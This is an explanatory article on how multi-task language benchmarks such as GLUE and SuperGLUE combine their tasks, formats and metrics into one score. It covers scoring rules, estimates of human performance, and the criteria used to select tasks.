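# Multi-task benchmark suites: how tasks, formats and metrics are combined into one score

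## What a multi-task suite is and how its scores are computed

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue, classify and answer questions about new text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are standardised tests with an answer key. A multi-task benchmark suite combines several benchmarks that test different skills, and usually reports one overall score. A much-copied example is GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). It combines nine English datasets, with texts ranging from film reviews to pairs of questions posted on Quora.

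Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, describe a benchmark as a set of datasets, one or more metrics and a way to aggregate the results. In a multi-task suite, each task is one dataset with one kind of question and its own score. The format is the shape of the input and output, such as a pair of sentences with a label, a passage with a multiple-choice question, or a prompt that calls for free text. The data often come from earlier research; none of GLUE's nine datasets was created from scratch. A metric turns a model's answers on one task into a number, and a final rule combines the task scores into the overall score. Colombo and colleagues observe that the field has put most of its effort into new datasets and metrics and little into this rule, which is often a plain average.

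Builders want a single number because a list of task scores does not rank models. One model may lead another on five tasks and trail on four, and a public leaderboard still has to place one of them first. Wang, Singh and colleagues also wanted to encourage models that carry knowledge from one task to another, and a model that excels at a single task gains little from an average over nine. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the harder successor to GLUE, aimed to provide "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general language understanding. The average may be of little use to a firm with a narrower need, such as sorting customer complaints.

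### Four kinds of task

Four kinds of task recur in the language suites. In natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, the model reads two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. If the first text is "All the shops on Mill Lane closed at noon on Friday", then "The bakery on Mill Lane was open at three on Friday" is a contradiction, and "The baker went home early" is neutral because it may or may not be true. Some datasets keep the three labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral) and others merge the last two into "not entailment".

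Question answering tasks come in several formats. The simplest gives the model a passage and a yes/no question about it. For example, the passage might be "The ferry to the island runs from May to September. In winter a small plane carries the post." The question might be "Can a visitor take the ferry in January?", and the correct answer is no. Other formats list candidate answers, of which several may be right, or blank out a name for the model to fill in.

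Coreference resolution means working out which person or thing a word refers to. In "Lena returned the ladder to Ruth because she had finished painting", "she" is Lena. If the ending is "because she wanted to start painting", "she" is Ruth. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the model needs some everyday knowledge about why people borrow ladders.

The fourth kind tests word sense in context. Each example contains two sentences that share a word, and the model must predict whether the word has the same meaning in both. For "The pitch was too wet for football" and "Her sales pitch lasted an hour", the correct answer is no.

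### Metrics for a single task

Most of the metrics come from four counts. In a task with two classes, positive and negative, true positives (TP) are positive items that the model labels positive, and false negatives (FN) are positive items that it labels negative. True negatives (TN) are negative items that it labels negative, and false positives (FP) are negative items that it labels positive. In an example task with 100 items, 10 are positive. Model A always answers "negative", so its counts are TP = 0, FP = 0, FN = 10 and TN = 90. Model B answers "positive" 20 times and is right in 8 of those cases, so its counts are TP = 8, FP = 12, FN = 2 and TN = 78. The table gives every metric multiplied by 100.

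| Metric | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 90 | 86 |
| Precision, positive class | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 40 |
| Recall, positive class | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 80 |
| F1, positive class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 53.3 |
| F1, negative class | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 94.7 | 91.8 |
| Macro F1 | unweighted average of the two F1 scores | 47.4 | 72.5 |
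| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0 by convention | 50 |

Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly, and it ranks the useless model first. Precision is the share of the model's "positive" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the truly positive items that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which reduces to the formula in the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. For example, a model with a precision of 100 and a recall of 10 gets an F1 of about 18, while the ordinary average is 55.

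F1 on one class excludes true negatives, so it depends on which class is called positive. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give a medical example with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. A classifier that labels 90 of the sick patients correctly but all 9 healthy ones wrongly still has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 95%.

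Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools the counts of all classes and then computes a single F1. When every item has exactly one right label and the model gives exactly one, micro F1 equals accuracy, because each mistake is both a false positive for one class and a false negative for another.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For model B the first gives 72.5 and the second 75.3. The two scores can differ by as much as 50 points, and the formulas can rank models differently. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that only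 23.8% of the overview papers for 42 classification contests printed a formula for their metric. In one contest, a team trained its system with the first formula in mind and learned too late that the organisers used the second.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true labels. It is −1 for a model that is always wrong, 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. GLUE uses it for a task with unbalanced classes. The formula becomes 0/0 for a model that always gives the same answer, but Chicco and Jurman get a value of 0 by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a very small number and letting it shrink. They recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for all two-class problems because it is high only when the model does well on both classes. In their medical example, MCC is −0.03, close to the score for guessing. Opitz shows that an additional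 error can sometimes raise a model's MCC, and he finds the formula hard to interpret. He advises choosing a metric for a stated reason and reporting more than one. That seems the better rule for a single task, though it leaves the builder of a suite with more numbers to combine.

Some formats need other metrics. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the model gets the whole answer, or the whole set of answers, right. Per-answer F1 (F1a) pools the candidate answers of all questions and computes one F1 over them. Suppose there are two questions with three candidate answers each. On the first, the model picks both right answers and nothing else. On the second, it picks the one right answer and a wrong one. Exact match is 50, since one of the two questions is entirely right. Per-answer F1 is 86, since there are three true positives, one false positive and no false negatives. When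 the answer is a short piece of text, token-level F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

When the answer is a number, such as a rating of how similar two sentences are, GLUE scores predictions by their Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions and ratings follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. The effect of swapping one metric for another on the overall score varies by suite, and in SuperGLUE it is large enough to matter.

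### From task scores to one score

Three kinds of mean turn up in the literature. For task scores x₁ to xₙ they are:

- arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n
- geometric mean = (x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 62.4 and a harmonic mean of 54. A model that scores 70 on all three tasks has a mean of 70 by every formula, so it ties with the first model on the arithmetic mean and ranks higher on the other two. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) draw on older work on computer performance to argue that the harmonic mean suits rates, the geometric mean suits normalised values, and the arithmetic mean is the worst choice. They also point out that the geometric and harmonic means can be hard to apply in practice, because a single zero makes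 the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean undefined, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can be negative.

Most suites use a macro-average, the arithmetic mean of the task scores, so every task counts equally whatever its size. The alternative is to pool all items and score them together. Suppose a model scores 50 on a task of 100 items and 90 on a task of 10,000. The macro-average is 70, while the pooled score is 89.6 because the large task almost entirely determines it. In the macro-average, one item of the small task counts as much as a hundred items of the large one. Small tasks also give noisier scores. Here the standard error, the typical error due to chance in which items are in the test, is about 5 points on the small task and 0.3 on the large one.

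Recent papers use both methods. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a paper on software agents that operate a computer through its screen, weights four interactive benchmarks equally in its overall score, whatever their task counts, but pools all 1,581 examples in a separate test of finding the right spot on the screen. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on workplace tasks, averages scores within each of six occupational domains and then across the domains, on the principle that an agent fit for production should be competent in all six. The human resources domain has 11 tasks and the procurement and operations domain has 23, so each human resources task counts about twice as much toward the overall score.

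With equal weights, a suite's score therefore depends on how the material was divided into tasks. The same problem arises in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to benchmark averages. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight in the model. A builder can explicitly choose unequal weights, using a weighted mean w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ whose weights add up to 1, but then has to justify them. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues weighted SuperGLUE's tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for unequal weights.

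### Whether points on different tasks are comparable

An arithmetic mean treats a point on one task as worth the same as a point on any other, which need not be true. Suppose model C scores 70 and 80 on two tasks and model D scores 50 and 98. C has the higher mean, 75 to 74. But D makes a tenth as many errors as C on the second task (2 per 100 answers against 20) and less than twice as many on the first (50 against 30). Somebody who cares about the ratio of right to wrong answers could replace each score p with its log-odds, ln(p / (100 − p)). D then leads, with a mean of 1.95 against 1.12. Both scales rank the models the same way on each task, but they space the scores differently, and the mean depends on that spacing.

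Measurement theory classifies scales using terms that go back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also represent equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) apply these distinctions to the evaluation of search engines. They call a statement meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every permissible change of scale. "Paris has a lower mean temperature than Rome" is meaningful because switching to Fahrenheit cannot reverse it. Comparing means on an ordinal scale is not, because squaring all the values keeps their order but can change which mean is higher. The arithmetic mean needs only an interval scale, while geometric and harmonic means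 need a ratio scale. In their experiments, remapping common search metrics to evenly spaced steps changed about 25% of the conclusions about which systems differed significantly.

In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022), Moffat rejects the conclusion that the usual metrics are unsound. He notes that university ranks are ordinal, so an assistant professor and a full professor can't be averaged, but each rank has a salary, and the average salary is meaningful. On this view, researchers may average any values if there is a reason outside the data for what each value is worth, such as its usefulness to a person searching. In their *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr wrote that reducing everything to a dispute over interval scales may hinder more than it helps.

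Moffat's condition is reasonable, but multi-task suites have trouble meeting it. Within one task, accuracy is easy to interpret because each item counts once. Across tasks, the builder has to decide how much a point on, say, coreference should count relative to a point on question answering, and few suites justify their choice. A statistical estimate of underlying ability doesn't settle the matter either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reviews the objection that any order-preserving transformation of such an estimate fits the data equally well.

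*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) lists other ways in which task scores differ, including the number of answer classes (and so the score that guessing earns), the range over which models' scores spread, and the room left for improvement at the top. Correcting for guessing deals with the first of these. Colombo and colleagues doubt that rescaling can make scores fully comparable, because it does not capture how hard a task is. Even if the scales matched perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether a strong result on one task should make up for a weak one on another, a question that *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) takes from voting theory. An arithmetic mean always allows strong results to offset weak ones.

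One way to avoid setting an exchange rate between metrics is to use only the order of the models on each task. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), an image-model benchmark whose metrics have incompatible units, ranks the models on each metric, averages the ranks within each task and then averages across tasks. Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so a lead of 0.1 points on a task counts for as much as a lead of 30 if no other model lies in between.

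## GLUE: nine tasks put into one sentence-classification format

In GLUE, a model reads one sentence or a pair of sentences and returns a label, except on STS-B, where it returns a similarity rating. Wang, Singh and colleagues set almost no other condition on how a model works, so it may use separate components for separate tasks. The last column of the table gives the approximate score a model gets without reading the text, either by always giving the same label or, on CoLA and STS-B, by answering at random.

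| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metrics | Score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation | 0 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy | 50 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy, F1 | 74 |
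| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson, Spearman | 0 |
| QQP | Do these two Quora questions ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy, F1 | 45 |
| MNLI | Does sentence 1 entail sentence 2, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy on two test sections | 33 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy | 50 |
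| RTE | Does sentence 1 entail sentence 2? | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy | 50 |
| WNLI | Does this sentence, with its pronoun filled in, follow from the original? | 634 | 146 | accuracy | 65 |

Most of the datasets already had this format. For RTE, the builders merged data from four yearly entailment contests and combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "not entailment". MNLI kept all three labels and has two test sections, one with texts from the same sources as the training data and one with texts from new sources. The labels for four of the test sets are private, so researchers upload their predictions to a website for scoring. QNLI and WNLI needed more work because the original tasks did not ask for a label.

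### From a question and a paragraph to QNLI

The source of QNLI is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each item has a question and a Wikipedia paragraph, and the model has to copy the answer out of the paragraph. Wang, Singh and colleagues converted it in four steps:

1. They paired each question with every sentence of its paragraph.
2. They labelled a pair positive if the sentence contained the answer.
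3. They dropped pairs in which the question and the sentence shared few words.
4. They balanced the rest. They kept all the cases in which the sentence most similar to the question was the wrong one, and an equal number in which the right sentence was the most similar but another came close.

Suppose the paragraph reads "The bridge opened in 1932. A storm closed the bridge in 1950", and the question is "When did the bridge open?" In SQuAD the model must return "1932". In QNLI it gets the question paired with each sentence separately, and should answer yes to the first pair, because that sentence contains the answer, and no to the second.

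The model no longer has to find the exact answer, so it gets full credit for picking the right sentence even if it would then copy the wrong words from it. But the conversion also made the task harder, because the model can't assume that the answer is present, and words shared between the question and a sentence are a poor guide to it. The builders had to replace the first release because a flaw let systems solve an easier problem than the intended one. *RoBERTa* (2019), which presents a retrained version of Google's language model BERT, reports that recent leaderboard entries compared the candidate sentences for a question and marked only one as positive. This brought back part of the original task, choosing among possible answers.

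### From a pronoun to WNLI

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, built so that changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large". Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. To make WNLI, Wang, Singh and colleagues used the whole sentence as the premise and replaced the pronoun with each candidate to form the hypotheses. In this example, the premise entails "The trophy was too large" but not "The suitcase was too large".

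WNLI has the model classify each candidate separately, whereas in the original Winograd Schema Challenge it compares the candidates and picks one. Suppose a model gives "The trophy was too large" a probability of 0.45 and "The suitcase was too large" 0.30. It would solve the original problem, because the right candidate has the higher probability. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, however, it answers "not entailment" both times and gets only one of the two WNLI items right. A model that always answers "not entailment" scores 65.1 on the test set, though it could not solve any of the original problems. Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that a model's WNLI score has no systematic correspondence with its score on the unconverted task, and they say the same of QNLI.

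By accident, some premises in WNLI's training set appear again in the development set, the data that researchers use for tuning, with the other candidate filled in and therefore the opposite label. A model can easily memorise the 634 training pairs, and if it does, it gets these development items wrong. Two of the GLUE baselines scored 9.9 on the development set, where random guessing would score about 50. The test sentences come from fiction books and do not repeat the training premises, but no baseline scored above 65.1 on them. Wang, Singh and colleagues therefore entered 65.1 for every model, so at launch one of the nine equally weighted task scores was the same for all of them.

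Kocijan and colleagues made progress by undoing the conversion. They located the pronoun by matching the hypothesis against the premise, blanked it out, and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to each noun in the gap. They reached 74.7, the first result above 65.1. The change of format alone did little, since BERT scored only 65.8 this way without further training. The rest of the gain came from training on a separate set of pronoun problems and on 2.4 million sentences they generated from Wikipedia, neither of which fits the entailment format. The RoBERTa team also dropped the entailment version. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper on Google's T5 model, uses none of WNLI's training data and turns its test items into questions about which noun the pronoun refers to.

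Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, measured how much such choices matter by giving RoBERTa the same sentences from SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task and varying how the model received the problem and how it was trained to answer. Test accuracy ranged from 67% to 86% across six set-ups. Letting the model choose among candidates, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy by an estimated 2 to 6 points. With only 146 test items, the standard error is about 3 points, so that estimated gain is uncertain, but chance does not explain the 19-point range across set-ups.

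Some researchers now leave the task out. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), which uses GLUE to test a training method, says this is standard practice because the task's data is adversarial. The average then covers eight tasks, so it is not comparable with a leaderboard score.

### One average over different zero points

GLUE's rule has two steps. If a task has several metrics, their plain average is the task score, and the overall score is the macro-average of the nine task scores. With m metrics on task t, and x for each result multiplied by 100:

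GLUE score = (1/9) · Σₜ (1/mₜ) · Σⱼ xₜⱼ

The best baseline at launch was a recurrent neural network that Wang, Singh and colleagues trained on all nine tasks together. It used word vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model. On MRPC it had an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 84.4, which average to a task score of 81.2. With the task scores in the table's order, its overall score was (33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.3 + 73.7 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1) / 9 = 70.0.

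GLUE chooses metrics task by task. It scores CoLA with the Matthews correlation because the classes are unbalanced. MRPC and QQP are also unbalanced, and for these GLUE follows common practice and reports F1 alongside accuracy. Adding F1 does not help much on MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are positive. A model that always answers "same meaning" has an accuracy of 68 and an F1 of 81, which average to a task score of about 74. On QQP, where 63% of the pairs are negative, always answering "same question" scores about 45, though this figure is rough because the training and test sets differ in balance.

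Guessing therefore earns 0 on CoLA, about 33 on MNLI and about 50 on SST-2. Averaging the last column of the table gives a GLUE score of about 41 for a model that guesses on every task. Going from guessing to a perfect score on CoLA adds 11.1 points to the overall score, but doing the same on SST-2 adds only 5.6, so weighting the raw scores equally gives CoLA about twice the influence of SST-2 for the same relative improvement.

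In GLUE's launch results, CoLA scores ranged from 0 to 35.0 across all the baselines, which accounted for a spread of 3.9 points in the overall score. SST-2 scores ranged from 80.0 to 90.4, which accounted for 1.2 points, and WNLI scores did not vary. CoLA's spread was wider partly because of its low zero point and partly because the task was hard for these models. Later researchers have re-ranked the GLUE leaderboard under other rules.

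### Two rival designs: SentEval and decaNLP

*SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) has the narrower aim of testing the quality of the vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that a model produces for a sentence. The toolkit leaves the model unchanged and trains a light classifier on its vectors, either logistic regression or a small network with one hidden layer. For a pair of sentences with vectors u and v, the classifier receives u, v, the absolute difference |u − v| and the element-wise product u∗v. For some similarity tasks, the toolkit trains no classifier and compares the angle between the vectors with human ratings. Conneau and Kiela also fixed the training settings, because on small datasets a minor difference in set-up can change the results a lot. They chose tasks that the field seemed to agree on, and their results table has a column for each task but no overall score.

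Since the classifier is weak, a high SentEval score mostly reflects what the vector contains. However, the model never processes two sentences together. Wang, Singh and colleagues objected that this rules out attention between sentences, which the best systems for translation and entailment use. They also found many of the tasks too close to sentiment analysis, and others almost solved. GLUE's baselines only partly support the objection about attention. The best fixed-vector model, GenSen, scored 66.2 against 70.0 for the best model with attention, but it led by about 6 points on STS-B.

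*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), usually shortened to decaNLP, turned ten tasks into question answering rather than sentence classification. The tasks include translation, summarisation and writing database queries. Every example consists of a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context is the English sentence. One model has to handle all ten tasks, and it uses the question to identify the task.

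The decaScore is the sum of the ten task scores, so it runs from 0 to 1,000. The best baseline reached 571.7. Contrary to what McCann and colleagues write, adding the scores does not avoid the problems of weighing different metrics against each other, because the sum ranks models exactly as an equally weighted average would. The metrics also use very different parts of the scale. The best baseline scored 86.4 on sentiment, measured by exact match, and 13.7 on translation, measured by BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. A good translation that uses different words from the reference loses BLEU points, so a score near 100 is out of reach in practice.

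McCann and colleagues also used Winograd schemas but, unlike WNLI, kept the original choice between candidates. They edited the sentences so that the answer is always a single word from the context, which the model has to produce. Their baselines still scored only 38 to 52 on the 82 validation questions, about what picking one of two names at random would give. In 2018 the schemas were too hard for these models in either format, so converting them to sentence classification does not fully explain why WNLI scores barely vary between models.

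Wang, Singh and colleagues called decaNLP more ambitious than GLUE but less immediately practical. GLUE allowed a separate model for each task. McCann and colleagues, who created decaNLP, gave no decaScore to a set of separately trained models, because such a set has no way to choose which model should answer. In 2019, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues thought GLUE's lightweight format and lack of restrictions had suited the work that followed.

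### The human estimate

Much of that work used fine-tuning, which takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on each task. OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8 on GLUE, and BERT scored 80.2. By 24 May 2019 the best score was 83.9, from a BERT variant nicknamed BigBird, and in early July the best score was 88.4.

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on GLUE to see how much room for improvement was left. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, with the answers available. Workers who got fewer than 65% of these right could not continue. Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 random test examples per task (145 for WNLI), collected answers to each from five different people, and took the majority vote, or the average rating for STS-B. These answers scored 87.1 under GLUE's scoring rule. The table shows each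 task's score, averaged over that task's metrics.

| Task | Best baseline at launch | BigBird, May 2019 | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | 81.2 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| STS-B | 73.3 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| QQP | 73.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 74.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 95.8 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
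| **Average** | **70.0** | **83.9** | **87.1** |
| Average without WNLI | 70.6 | 86.2 | 85.9 |

In May, humans led only because of WNLI. On the other eight tasks, BigBird was already level with the crowdworkers, allowing for a difference in QNLI versions. The crowdworkers had answered the older version, on which BERT had scored 1.6 points lower than on the new one. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues report a best WNLI result of 90.4 by the time the top overall score reached 88.4. A rise from 65.1 to 90.4 on WNLI adds 2.8 points to the overall score, more than twice the July leader's 1.3-point lead over the human estimate. The date a model passed the human score therefore depended heavily on when researchers found a way around the WNLI format.

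Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative, and it is best read as what non-experts can do after a few minutes of practice. On CoLA, linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, about 5 points above the crowdworkers. On QQP, Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the dataset's labels, whereas the models had learned those labels from 364,000 examples. Matching BigBird on QQP and MRPC would have raised the crowdworkers' overall score by about 1.9 points, more than the July margin. On the test items where all five workers agreed, the human score was 93.7 and BERT's was 83.5.

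The comparison would look very different if people and models had equal training. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its score fell to 68.5. The human estimate does err upwards in one respect, because a majority vote of five people usually beats a single person. The 87.1 can therefore support the claim that GLUE had little room left for ranking models, but it is weak evidence that the models understood English better than people do.

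### The diagnostic set

GLUE also includes a test that does not count towards the overall score. Wang, Singh and colleagues wrote its 1,100 entailment examples by hand and tagged each with the linguistic phenomena it involves, such as double negation or common sense. They labelled each sentence pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second sentence does not entail the first, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight.

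The model answers the diagnostic examples with its MNLI classifier. The metric is R₃, a three-class version of the Matthews correlation, so guessing still scores 0. To check whether the wording gave away the answers, the builders trained two simple classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair. These scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance. Six language researchers labelled 100 of the examples and averaged an R₃ of 0.80, while the best baseline at launch reached 0.28. The human score is an average over individual experts, so it is not comparable with the crowdworkers' majority-vote score.

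In July 2019, when the leading GLUE score had passed the human estimate, the best result on the diagnostic set was 0.42. Models scored near or below chance on some phenomena. They had improved on double negation but still failed on sentences with "or". Wang, Singh and colleagues had warned against using the set to measure general performance, since they chose its examples to cover particular phenomena, not to match the mix of sentences in real use. The set still showed gaps that the average over nine tasks had hidden, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept it in SuperGLUE, which also mixes several task formats.

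## SuperGLUE: choosing eight tasks in different formats

With so little room left on GLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept only RTE and the Winograd schemas, which they considered its two hardest tasks, and openly invited other researchers to propose new ones. About 30 proposals arrived. The builders looked for tasks that met six criteria:

- substance: the task tests whether a system can understand English texts and reason about them
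- difficulty: current systems fail on it, but most college-educated English speakers can solve it, which rules out medical notes and scientific papers
- evaluability: an automatic metric agrees well with human judgements of the output
- public data: training data already exist, since new datasets carry more risk, and ideally the test labels are private
- simple format: researchers need no special model design to handle the inputs and outputs
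- licence: researchers may use and redistribute the data

The builders rejected QuAC, in which a model answers a series of questions in a conversation, and STREUSLE, in which it marks multi-word expressions and sorts words into broad classes of meaning. They feared that the formats of these tasks would lead researchers to focus on designs that work for only one task. They also rejected many medical datasets because the owners release the data only to people with explicit permission.

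The builders compared a fine-tuned BERT with crowdworkers on the remaining proposals. Each worker practised on up to 30 examples and could check every answer. Workers who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could go on to the test. Five workers then answered each of 100 randomly chosen examples, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. The builders dropped a task if people without long training found it too hard, or if BERT came too close to the human score. The table lists five of the dropped tasks.

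| Rejected task | What the model decides | Metric | BERT | Humans | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Do these two similarly worded sentences mean the same? | accuracy | 91.9 | 84 | −7.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | Is this question insincere? | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 | −0.5 |
| GAP | Does the pronoun refer to name A, name B or neither? | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 3.9 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | Does this description fit the marked phrase? | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 5.2 |
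| Query Well-Formedness | Is this search query a well-formed question? | accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 | 6.1 |

### Selecting by the gap between humans and BERT

The largest human lead in the table is 6.1 points, and the smallest among the eight chosen tasks is 10.5, so the cut-off lay between the two, although the builders state no number. Bowman, who helped build SuperGLUE, and Dahl write in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that BERT had already matched or beaten a majority vote of crowdworkers on most of the submissions. The published figures are less clear-cut, since people still led on three of the five tasks above.

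Choosing tasks this way widens the gap between people and models. On average, humans led BERT by 1.4 points on the five rejected tasks and by 20.8 points on the eight chosen ones. With all thirteen weighted equally, the lead would have been about 13 points. These averages are rough because they mix accuracy and F1, but the gap at launch clearly reflects the choice of tasks as well as the models, so it is poor evidence of how far language models trailed people in general.

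The method also ties the suite to what BERT did badly and crowdworkers did well in early 2019, so a new system's skill at paraphrase detection doesn't affect its score. Bowman and Dahl criticise a stricter version of this method, in which researchers keep only the individual examples that a particular model gets wrong. A new model can then top the leaderboard just by making different mistakes, and the test no longer covers skills that the old model had mastered. SuperGLUE has a milder form of the problem because its builders selected whole tasks, such as BoolQ, where BERT still answered 77% of the questions correctly.

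The human scores are uncertain too. SuperGLUE's builders acknowledge that the scores they collected depend on the clarity of the instructions and the workers' effort, so they may have dropped PAWS-Wiki partly because people misunderstood it. For four of the chosen tasks, they took the human scores from earlier papers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) compares how researchers obtained these scores. The ReCoRD workers earned $3.60 an hour, while the workers SuperGLUE's builders hired earned $23.75. The WiC score is an average over individuals, while the RTE score is Nangia and Bowman's more generous majority vote. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions, while models answer all of them.

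### The eight tasks

The last column of the table shows how many points higher humans scored than BERT when SuperGLUE launched, averaged over both metrics for tasks that have two.

| Task | What the model decides | Source of the texts | Training examples | Test examples | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to this question about a passage yes or no? | Google queries, Wikipedia | 9,427 | 3,245 | 11.6 |
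| CB | Does the text entail a clause inside it, contradict it, or neither? | newspaper, fiction, conversations | 250 | 250 | 17.7 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect? | blogs, photography encyclopedia | 400 | 500 | 29.4 |
| MultiRC | Which of the candidate answers are right? | seven domains, including news and fiction | 5,100 | 1,800 | 19.9 |
| ReCoRD | Which name from the article fills the gap? | CNN, Daily Mail | 101,000 | 10,000 | 19.9 |
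| RTE | Does sentence 1 entail sentence 2? | news, Wikipedia | 2,500 | 3,000 | 22.0 |
| WiC | Does the word have the same sense in both sentences? | dictionaries and similar resources | 6,000 | 1,400 | 10.5 |
| WSC | Does the marked pronoun refer to the marked noun? | fiction books (test set) | 554 | 146 | 35.7 |

The MultiRC figures count questions, each of which has about five candidate answers. The copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, contains 27,243 answers for training and 9,693 for testing. Three tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples. A model can learn little about a task from 250 examples, so it has to rely on knowledge learned from other data.

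Four of the eight tasks are question answering, so they make up half of the overall score. GLUE's only question-answering task was QNLI, which turned questions into sentence pairs. The new tasks make the model read longer texts and use different kinds of knowledge. BoolQ takes questions that Google users typed for their own purposes and pairs each with a Wikipedia paragraph. MultiRC questions require facts from several sentences, and the model has to judge each candidate answer separately because more than one can be right. For example, if a passage reads "Ines left her keys at the bakery. The bakery shuts at noon, and she noticed at three" and the question is "Could she fetch them that afternoon?", both "No" and "Not until it reopened" are right. COPA tests knowledge about causes. If the premise is "The milk had turned sour", the model should prefer "The fridge had lost power overnight"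 to "The bottle had a blue label". In ReCoRD, the model reads a news article and fills a gap in a statement about it with a person, place or organisation from the article.

Of the two entailment tasks, RTE covers many kinds of inference, while CommitmentBank (CB) covers only one. Each CB text contains a clause inside a larger sentence, and the label depends on how committed the writer seems to be to the truth of that clause. For example, "Petra forgot that the shop had closed" commits the writer to the shop having closed, but "Petra hopes that the shop has closed" does not. WSC tests coreference, which often depends on everyday knowledge, and WiC tests the meaning of a single word in context. The tasks involve understanding text at levels from single words to whole paragraphs.

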